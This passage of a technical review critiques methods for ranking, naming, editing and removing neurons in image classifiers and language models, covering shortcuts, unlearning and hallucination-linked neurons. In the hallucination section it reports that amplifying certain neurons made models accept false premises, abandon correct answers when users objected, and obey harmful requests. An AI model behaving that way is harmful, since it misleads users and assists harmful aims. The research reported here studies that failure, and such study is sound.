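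Dalal and colleagues mistake the false-alarm rate for the chance that a detection is wrong. The neuron for "buffet" exceeds 20% of its maximum on 12.4% of images without a buffet, and they conclude that its detections are wrong at most about 12% of the time. But as with the monarch butterflies, the share of detections that are wrong depends on how common the concept is. If only 1% of images showed a buffet, over 90% of the neuron's detections would be wrong.

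The rates also vary between sources of images. Many fell when the researchers switched from Google Images to photographs like those the network had learned from. But the rate for "buffet" at this threshold doubled to 25.8%, and the rate for "cross walk" rose from 6.8% to 16.4%.

### Ranking and naming in one system

In *WWW*, Ahn, Kim and Kim rank neurons by their importance to each class and name them automatically. They score a neuron on one image by the absolute value of gradient times activation, then average this over the images of a class. They call the result a Shapley value, although it approximates the effect of removing one neuron from an otherwise intact network. Because they take the absolute value, a neuron that counts against the class can also reach the top of the list, and a reader could easily mistake its name for a reason for the decision.

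To name a neuron, they use CLIP to compare its top images with every noun in a dictionary. They subtract the similarity to an empty phrase, such as "a photo of", from each word's similarity, and keep every word that scores above a set fraction of the best score. Subtracting the same amount from every word doesn't change which word fits best, but it makes the cutoff stricter. Suppose two words have similarities of 0.30 and 0.28, and the fraction is 90%. Without the subtraction, the second word passes, since 0.28 exceeds 0.27. If the empty phrase has a similarity of 0.20, the scores become 0.10 and 0.08, and the second word fails because 0.08 is below the new cutoff of 0.09.

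Ahn and colleagues tested their naming method on the 1,000 output neurons of a ResNet-50, where the right answer is the name of the class. With a list of about 80,000 nouns, the exact class name was among the chosen words for 64.5% of the neurons, compared with 45.6% for CLIP-Dissect. With a list of only 1,200 concepts, most of which are not ImageNet classes, the rates were 9.1% for their method and 10.8% for CLIP-Dissect. Having known answers makes these tests useful, but accuracy is probably lower for hidden neurons, which don't learn to respond to one named thing as output neurons do.

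### A text classifier with 64 neurons

Das, Dalal and Hitzler extended the approach to text in *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data* (December 2025). Their network, an LSTM (an older design that reads text word by word), sorts news items into world, sports, business and science/technology with 90% accuracy. They studied the 64 neurons in its last hidden layer. For each neuron, they took words that were prominent in texts that activated it strongly and rare in texts that did not, and matched them to nouns in the dictionary WordNet.

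Eleven neurons were never active or yielded no usable nouns, which left 53. For each of these, GPT-4 wrote 20 sentences with the neuron's concepts and 20 without them. A label passed if at least 80% of the sentences with the concepts strongly activated the neuron. On the first half of the sentences, 31 labels passed. On the second half, 25 of the 31 passed again, and for 23 of those 25 the difference in activation between the two kinds of sentence was statistically significant.

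Those p-values deserve some caution. For most of the neurons, the test statistic has the most extreme value possible with ten sentences of each kind, which would mean that every sentence with the concept activated the neuron more than every sentence without it. But for neuron 1, two of the ten sentences with the concept fell below the threshold and one of the ten without it rose above, so the statistic and these counts can't both be correct for the same activations.

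The labels are less specific than they look. Of the 25 consistent neurons, seven are labeled "Iraq, Gaza Strip, Baghdad" in some order, and most of the rest have labels about software, companies or sports leagues. These topics are close to the classifier's four classes. A neuron that responds to world news in general would pass the test for "Iraq" just as well as one that responds specifically to Iraq. Testing the neurons on world news that mentions none of these places would distinguish the two.

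Das and colleagues conclude that the concepts activate the neurons and thereby influence the network's output. Their experiment supports only the first claim, because they never removed a neuron or measured its contribution to a class. They could test the second with little compute by zeroing the "software" neurons and checking whether the network still recognises technology news.

### Groups of neurons

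The skyscraper results suggest that several neurons together can identify a feature better than one. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) uses groups of neurons as the basic unit of explanation, partly to cope with polysemantic neurons. The method starts from a class's logit and works backwards through the layers. For each neuron it reaches, it records the 50 image patches that activate that neuron most, then looks for up to 16 neurons in the previous layer whose removal would change that set of patches most. Testing every combination would take far too long, so the method uses integrated gradients to choose the neurons.

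Next, they sort each neuron's patches into clusters of similar images, and put neurons with similar clusters into the same group. A neuron that responds to both bees and petals can join two groups. To judge whether an image contains a group's feature, they combine the activations of its neurons, each divided by its maximum:

$$M(x)=\Big(\prod_{j\in G}\frac{a_j(x)}{a_j^{\max}}\Big)^{1/|G|}$$

This geometric mean is high only if every neuron in the group $G$ is active. Two neurons at 90% and 1% of their maximums get a score of 0.09, while an ordinary average would give 0.46. So one polysemantic neuron responding to something else can't raise the score much by itself.

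Cao and colleagues used the groups to explain why a ResNet-50 misclassifies some photographs as bees. Other researchers had noticed that captions of images labelled "bee" often mention flower petals, but the word's frequency doesn't show that the network uses petals. *NeurFlow* found a group for pink petals and another for green backgrounds, and most of the misclassified images scored high on both. Masking either group changed the probabilities enough that the network no longer predicted "bee", while masking random neurons had almost no effect. The images whose bee logit fell most showed petals or green backgrounds, which also supports the names given to the groups.

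This is much better evidence for a shortcut than a name alone, but it doesn't show how much the network needs these groups to recognise real bees. Since neurons can belong to several groups, masking the "petal" group may also remove part of what detects the insect.

### Husky or malamute?

Similar classes often share their top features, as the beagle and the English foxhound did. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, found the same with two sled dog breeds, Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes. They first explained each class separately, by extracting six directions that support the class from a hidden layer and showing image patches that match each direction. For both breeds, the patches showed the same noses, eyes and ears.

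They then trained a linear classifier to separate the activations that support one breed from those that support the other. They kept only the activations on the malamute side, gave more weight to those further from the boundary, and extracted six directions again. Three of these now showed dog feet on grass, plain grass and the tops of human heads, none of which has anything to do with the breed.

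To test the human heads, they pasted a person into the corner of 60 images that the network had labelled "husky".

| Image | Average probability of "husky" | Average probability of "malamute" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.377 | 0.203 |
| With a person pasted in | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| With a black shape in the same place | 0.342 | 0.189 |

The black shape shows that covering part of the image explains little of the change. But Herdt and Otero Baguer used a single cut-out of a person, from a photograph the network had labelled "malamute", so something about it other than the person may have contributed. People cut from husky photographs would be a good control.

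The method uses directions rather than single neurons, but the contrastive score $D_j(c,r)$ is a direct equivalent in the penultimate layer. If a grass neuron ranked high for "malamute rather than husky", it would need the same kind of test as the human heads, such as moving the same dog from snow to grass.

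## Changing decisions by editing the ranked neurons

When a ranking shows that a classifier relies on a shortcut, such as grass for "malamute", someone who wants to fix the classifier can use the ranking to choose candidate neurons to edit. A lasting edit has to leave the other classes working, whereas a removal experiment can damage them because the researcher only measures the damage and then restores the neurons.

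### Ways to edit a neuron

Most edits replace a neuron's activation with another value. This value can be zero or the mean, as in removal experiments. Damping is gentler and multiplies the activation by a factor between 0 and 1. Boosting instead raises the activation to make a class or behaviour more likely. All of these edits affect every class that uses the neuron.

The penultimate layer allows a narrower edit, because each neuron there has a separate weight to each logit. Setting $w_{c,j}$ to zero removes neuron $j$'s contribution to class $c$ without changing its contributions to other classes.

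Suppose someone wants to stop the four-neuron classifier from predicting "cat" and can only edit n2, which adds 2.0 to both the cat and dog logits.

| Edit to n2 | Cat logit on a cat | Dog logit on a cat | Dog logit on a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| Zero it | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Halve it | 2.6 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Replace it with its mean over the classes (1.4) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
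| Cut only its contribution to cat | 1.6 | 3.1 | 5.5 |

Only the last edit changes the prediction on the average cat, and it leaves the dog logit unchanged. The others lower both logits by the same amount, so the cat logit is still 0.5 higher.

Cutting a single contribution isn't possible in earlier layers, where one activation influences all the logits through the layers in between. Cutting a contribution also leaves the activation unchanged, so the network still holds the information n2 carries.

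### Measuring collateral damage

Let $\Delta_k$ be the drop in accuracy on class $k$ after an edit aimed at class $c$. With $K$ classes, the usual measure of collateral damage is the average drop on the others:

$$\text{collateral}(c)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq c}\Delta_k$$

This average can hide a large loss on one class, just as overall accuracy did for the bed neuron, so it's worth reporting the worst-affected class too. The average also misses false alarms. If an edited network labels every cat "dog", accuracy on dogs doesn't fall, but the label "dog" becomes much less reliable.

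Editing a language model can also damage abilities unrelated to the classes. Two common checks for this are perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

### Zeroing a neuron only within a range

Editing the top-ranked neurons for one class is likely to harm performance on other classes that share those neurons. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* measured this overlap in the 2019 language model GPT-2, after training it further to classify texts. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, the top 30% of neurons for positive reviews overlapped with the top 30% for negative ones by more than 60%.

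The study treats this overlap as evidence of polysemantic neurons, but the ranking method probably explains part of it. Two random lists of that length would share 30% of their neurons. The study also ranks neurons by mean absolute activation on a class, so neurons that are active on everything rank near the top of every list.

Its remedy, NeuronLens, relies on different classes producing activations of different sizes. For each top neuron, it computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the activations on the target class, then zeroes the neuron only when its activation falls close to that mean:

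$$a_j\;\rightarrow\;\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \mu-2.5\sigma\le a_j\le\mu+2.5\sigma\\ a_j & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The activations roughly followed a bell curve, so this range covers about 99% of the target class's activations. How many of another class's activations the edit changes depends on how far apart the two classes' means are. Suppose a neuron averages 4 on business news with a standard deviation of 1, so the range is 1.5 to 6.5. If it averages 8 on sports news with the same standard deviation, the edit leaves 93% of the sports activations unchanged, but if it averages 5, the edit zeroes 93% of them.

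The next table compares this with zeroing the same neurons completely. AG-News has four classes of news, and DBPedia-14 has 14 classes of encyclopedia article. BERT and GPT-2 had further training on the task, while Llama-3.2-3B, a newer and larger model, used a few examples in its prompt instead. Losses are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Model and data | Target class, whole neurons | Other classes, whole neurons | Target class, range only | Other classes, range only |
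|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG-News | 27.1 | −1.2 | 26.1 | −1.3 |
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 15.5 | 84.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 81.0 | 15.4 | 78.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AG-News | 93.4 | 66.0 | 93.5 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DBPedia-14 | 99.2 | 91.2 | 98.6 | 66.3 |

The range edit suppresses the target class about as well as zeroing whole neurons, with much less collateral damage in GPT-2. But in Llama it still cost the other news classes nearly half their accuracy, which is far too much for most uses. (The negative losses for BERT are small gains, perhaps because the network stopped mistaking other texts for the target class.)

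One reason for the damage is that the activations for different classes overlap more than the method assumes. On AG-News, the activations for two classes overlapped by more than half in 56% of comparisons in Llama, 50% in GPT-2 and 28% in BERT. The gap between Llama and GPT-2 is too small to explain such different losses by itself. Before editing, Llama also gave the right class a lower average probability than GPT-2 did (74% compared with 93%), so a smaller disturbance could change its answers.

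These edits are also large, covering 50% of the neurons in the penultimate layer of BERT and GPT-2 and 30% in Llama, so they don't show that a few neurons control each class. Both kinds of edit use the same neurons, so comparing them shows the benefit of using a range, but not how much damage editing a random half of the layer would do.

The range edit also looks slightly better than it is when judged by accuracy alone. On AG-News, the range edit lowered GPT-2's average confidence in the right answer for the other classes by 22.3 points, compared with 16.3 points for zeroing whole neurons.

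The edits did less harm to Llama's general abilities. Its perplexity was 7.0 before any edit, and its MMLU accuracy was 53%.

| Classes targeted | Perplexity, whole neurons | Perplexity, range only | MMLU, whole neurons | MMLU, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 12.8 | 8.0 | 51.0% | 53.3% |
| Emotions (short texts) | 11.6 | 8.1 | 52.6% | 52.6% |
| DBPedia-14 | 12.2 | 7.9 | 50.7% | 53.5% |

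MMLU scores barely changed even when accuracy on the other news classes fell by 66 points, so a good MMLU score is weak evidence that an edit was precise.

The study also tried gentler replacements on Llama. Halving whole neurons raised perplexity by 2.9 to 3.7, and setting them to their average on Wikipedia text raised it by 7.4 to 8.8. Limiting either edit to the range kept the rise to about 0.8 or less. The variant the study recommends, adaptive damping, adjusts the strength within the range:

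$$a_j\;\rightarrow\;0.5\,\frac{|a_j-\mu|}{2.5\sigma}\,a_j$$

This edit sets an activation at the target class's mean to zero and halves one at the edge of the range. When the target was the first DBPedia class, the other classes lost 21.5 points with this edit and 55.1 with one that replaced activations in the range with the Wikipedia average. A gentler edit would probably do less harm, so a fair comparison should also match the loss on the target class.

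The choice of layer also matters. When each of GPT-2's 12 layers was edited in turn to suppress emotions, edits in the second and third layers lowered scores on the other emotions by more than 50 points. In the last layer, zeroing whole neurons lowered the target emotion's score by about 57 points and the others by 6, or 4.5 with the range. This is another reason to edit late in the network.

### Removing a shortcut from one logit

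To stop a feeder from triggering "hummingbird", it's enough to change how the feeder affects that one logit. SpuFix, the edit by Neuhaus and colleagues, does this with the principal components of the neurons' contributions. Each component $l$ adds an amount $\alpha_l(x)$ to the logit of class $c$ on image $x$, measured from the average for that class. If $S_c$ is the set of components that people have marked as spurious, the edited logit is

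$$z_c^{\text{fix}}(x)=z_c(x)-\sum_{l\in S_c}\max\big(\alpha_l(x),\,0\big)$$

In the invented hummingbird class from the previous section, SpuFix removes the 3.4 that the feeder component adds on images with a feeder and keeps the −0.6 on images without one. The feeder's average contribution of 0.6 remains in the constant part of the logit, so an empty feeder still adds 0.6 instead of 4.

The edit never raises a logit, so it can't create new false alarms for "hummingbird". The main risk is that the network misses some real hummingbirds. The edit is therefore much safer for other classes than zeroing the neurons that respond to feeders, because those neurons might also help recognise flowers or bottles.

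To test it, Neuhaus and colleagues built Spurious ImageNet, a dataset with 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features, all showing the feature without the class object. For each class, they used the AUC to measure how well the predicted probability separates these photographs from test images of the real class. For hummingbirds, an AUC of 0.5 would mean that a photograph of an empty feeder is as likely as not to get a higher hummingbird probability than a photograph of a hummingbird.

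| Classifier | Mean AUC before | Mean AUC after | ImageNet accuracy before | ImageNet accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on a larger ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| EVA-G | 0.919 | 0.925 | 89.8% | 89.8% |

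The ResNet-50 improved most, but the test is biased in its favour. Neuhaus and colleagues found the spurious components in this network and then used them to search for the test photographs, so the edit removes the signal used to select those photographs. The smaller gains on the other classifiers better indicate what SpuFix can do for a strong network. Those gains are modest, but the edit barely reduces accuracy.

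The ResNet-50's loss of 0.6 points is partly a good sign. For classes such as "puck", the cropped test image often doesn't show the object, so a network can only classify the image correctly by using the surroundings.

Transferring the edit to another classifier requires finding the same feature among different neurons. Neuhaus and colleagues run the training images of the class through both networks. Let $\tilde u(x)$ be the vector of contributions in the new network, and $\bar{\tilde u}$ its mean over those images. They look for the direction $b_l$ of length 1 along which the new network's contributions vary most closely with $\alpha_l$ in the old one:

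$$b_l=\frac{\sum_x\big(\tilde u(x)-\bar{\tilde u}\big)\,\alpha_l(x)}{\left\|\sum_x\big(\tilde u(x)-\bar{\tilde u}\big)\,\alpha_l(x)\right\|}$$

If the feeder component is high on 100 of the images, the numerator is mostly a sum of the new network's contributions on those images, minus the average. The matched directions for a class may not be at right angles, so the method expresses each image's contributions as a combination of them to avoid subtracting anything twice, then removes the positive parts as before. This doesn't require labeling new images or retraining the network.

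### Removing a class, and checking that it is gone

SpuFix changes the network's decisions but not its hidden activations. That isn't enough if the goal is to make the network forget a class, for example because a privacy law requires a company to delete that class's training data. Research on this problem is called machine unlearning.

The approach closest to a class-wise ranking prunes the channels that respond most specifically to the class to be forgotten. *Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning* (2025) finds these channels by comparing activations between classes and weakens them within milliseconds. It reports complete forgetting with minimal loss of accuracy on the remaining classes of three sets of small images, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The method also adds a penalty during training that makes the filters less similar to one another, so that fewer of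 them serve several classes. A network trained without this penalty would probably lose more accuracy on the remaining classes.

Older methods relied less on individual neurons. *Multi-Class Unlearning for Image Classification via Weight Filtering* (2023) learns which filters to switch on or off for each class in one round of further training, so that a user can later remove any class. *Deep Unlearning* (Kodge, Saha and Roy, 2023) estimates one set of directions in activation space for the class to forget and another for the classes to keep. It removes from the first set what it shares with the second, then changes the weights to suppress the directions that remain. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, accuracy on the removed class fell below 1%, while accuracy on the other classes fell by about 1.5%.

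A classifier's accuracy on a class can fall to near zero while the network still represents that class. Lowering the cat bias in the four-neuron classifier by 100 would stop it from ever predicting "cat", but every hidden activation would stay the same, and adding 100 back would fully restore the original predictions. Hatami (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, found versions of this problem in existing methods. Some relied heavily on shifting biases in the final layer, and some left the structure of the forgotten class intact in deep layers.

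Training a probe on the hidden layers is one way to check whether the class is recoverable. Even a network never trained on cats will respond differently to cats and trucks, and a probe can use that difference. A network retrained from scratch without the class, which Hatami uses, is therefore a better standard than chance accuracy. Hatami's method removes directions specific to the forgotten class from the weights at several depths, and it came closer to the retrained network than some earlier methods.

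A membership inference attack tests whether an outsider can tell that a particular image was in the training data. Both *Deep Unlearning* and *Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning* report good results against such attacks. These results are useful evidence about privacy, but they don't show whether a little retraining would bring the class back.

### Adding a class from a description

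Rankings can also help a network recognise a class it has never seen. Selvaraju and colleagues developed a method for this in 2018 called Neuron Importance-Aware Weight Transfer (NIWT). It predicts from a written description which neurons ought to matter for the new class, then fits the class's weights to match. The method has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient score of every neuron in one layer for each familiar class.
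2. Learn a linear map from class descriptions to these scores. A description can be a list of attributes, such as "striped" or "has hooves".
3. Apply the map to the description of the new class to get predicted scores $\hat g_c$. Add an output for the class with random weights $w_c$, and adjust them until the actual scores $g_c$ resemble the predicted ones.

The last step minimises

$$1-\frac{\hat g_c\cdot g_c}{\|\hat g_c\|\,\|g_c\|}+\lambda\,\|w_c-\bar w\|$$

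The first two terms measure the difference in direction between the two sets of scores. The last term keeps the new weights close to $\bar w$, the average weights of the familiar classes. Without it, the new logits could be systematically too low or too high. Fitting the weights requires no images of the new class.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested NIWT on 50 animal species and 200 bird species, holding out some of each as new classes. The network had to choose among all the species. The harmonic mean in the table is high only if accuracy is good on both familiar and new species. All four networks had further training on the familiar species.

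| Network and data | New species | Familiar species | Harmonic mean | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, animals | 35.3% | 75.5% | 48.1 | 38.2 |
| VGG-16, birds | 31.5% | 44.9% | 37.0 | 36.0 |
| ResNet-101, animals | 42.3% | 38.8% | 40.5 | 34.9 |
| ResNet-101, birds | 20.7% | 41.8% | 27.7 | 34.5 |

NIWT had the highest harmonic mean on each dataset, even though the researchers tuned the competing methods on the test data. But it lost on birds with ResNet-101 and in every comparison where the networks had no further training beyond their final weights.

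Adding classes also lowers accuracy on the original ones, because a new class's logit can exceed the correct class's logit. When the familiar species were the only options, the VGG-16 correctly classified 92.3% of the animals and 74.8% of the birds. With the new species added, its accuracy on the familiar ones fell to 75.5% for animals and 44.9% for birds.

On animals, the harmonic mean was 48.1 with scores from the last convolutional layer but only 1 with scores from the penultimate layer. In the penultimate layer, the gradient score is the weight itself, so the method has to predict the new weights directly from the description. With an earlier layer, it can build them from connections the network has already learned.

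Models such as CLIP can now recognise a new class from its name alone, so NIWT is mainly of historical interest as a classifier. Its use of a ranking is still unusual because it specifies which neurons should matter and then builds a class that uses them.

### Neurons associated with hallucination

Researchers have applied the same ideas to language models by treating true and false answers as two classes. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for neurons that predict hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements from a model. It used 1,000 trivia questions that a model answered correctly ten times out of ten and 1,000 that it always got wrong.

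They scored each neuron in the feed-forward layers by its share of its layer's output. If $h$ is the layer's output and $h^{(j)}$ is the part that comes from neuron $j$, the score is

$$\text{CETT}_j=\frac{\|h^{(j)}\|}{\|h\|}$$

A probe with an L1 penalty then selected neurons whose high scores predicted false answers. These neurons made up less than 0.1% of all neurons in each of six models. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe on these neurons identified false answers to trivia questions with 82.7% accuracy, compared with 68.4% for a probe on the same number of random neurons.

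To test whether the neurons affect behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3. The models generally became more compliant as the factor rose. They accepted false premises more often, followed misleading text, abandoned correct answers when a user objected, and obeyed harmful requests. There were exceptions. For example, the smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, gave in to objections more often at first and then less often as the factor rose.

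These tests measure compliance, and Gao and colleagues don't conclude from them that switching the neurons off would make a model more truthful. They write that simple suppression isn't enough for effective control, and that reducing hallucination without making the model less helpful is still a challenge.

Later studies found that editing these neurons doesn't work on factual questions. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) repeated the selection in six subject areas and zeroed the neurons in three models. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) did so in two versions of Gemma.

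| Study and model | Measure | Before | Selected neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaddi and Vaddi, three models | Change in hallucination rate | – | +0.19 points | About 0 |
| Cavus and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B | Accuracy on trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% |
| Cavus and colleagues, MedGemma 4B | Accuracy on biomedical questions | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% |

Vaddi and Vaddi found no statistically significant change. Cavus and colleagues found statistically significant effects, which they take as support for a causal role. But suppressing the hallucination neurons lowered accuracy, the opposite of the desired effect. On trivia, removing random neurons from the same layers caused a drop more than half as large.

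Backup neurons could explain why zeroing so few neurons has so little effect. Cavus and colleagues selected 22 neurons in Gemma 3 4B across three datasets and found that 19 were strongly correlated with neurons they had not selected, as expected with an L1 penalty. They edited nine neurons on trivia, while Gao and colleagues had selected about 35 in the same model.

A study of medical questions makes that explanation less likely to be complete. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested four models and detected false answers with an AUC between 0.77 and 0.86. Random sets of 500 neurons did almost as well as the best probe. They then tried to change the answers by editing the top neurons, and by shifting activations along directions that combine many neurons, which should get around the backups. Neither method gave reliable control, and editing the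 top neurons worked barely better than editing random ones.

The selected neurons may also depend on the subject. When Vaddi and Vaddi trained probes on one subject and tested them on another, the average AUC fell from 0.783 to 0.563. Some probes did worse than chance, so neurons that predicted errors in one subject predicted correct answers in another. However, the six subjects also involved different tasks, including judging the tone of financial news and finding security flaws in code, and the study counted any wrong answer as a hallucination. The poor transfer may therefore reflect different kinds of mistake as much as different subjects.

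### Neurons for personality traits

Boosting neurons can have a larger effect than removing them, but spillover is still a problem. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, studied how language models represent the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. They asked the models which trait each of 60 statements from a personality questionnaire describes. This tests whether a model recognises a trait, not what personality the model has.

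For each trait, they ranked feed-forward neurons by how well their activations separated that trait's statements from the rest. They then tried to change Llama-3-8B's answer from one trait to another. They boosted the top 30% of neurons for the new trait to near their maximum on that trait's statements, and suppressed the top 30% for the original trait to near their minimum on other statements.

When applied to a single layer, the combined edit produced the intended trait, as read by a probe, more than 80% of the time for some traits. Boosting alone also caused little spillover to unintended traits. With suppression alone, about four times as many readings went to unintended traits as to the intended one. This makes sense, because suppression weakens the original trait without favouring any particular replacement.

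The model's own answers were much harder to control. Editing neurons throughout the network produced the intended answer at most about half the time, and only for some traits. Attempts to induce agreeableness or negative emotionality often produced "extraversion" instead. Editing only one layer, which had worked well on the probe, changed almost none of the answers.

The success with the probe is less impressive than it sounds, because the edit forces nearly a third of a layer's neurons to values typical of the intended trait, and the probe was trained to recognise that trait from the same layer. Harada and Hamada also appear to have selected the neurons and tested the edits on the same 60 statements. Testing the edits on new statements, and comparing them with equally strong boosts to random sets of neurons, would show how much of the remaining effect on the answers is specific to the trait.
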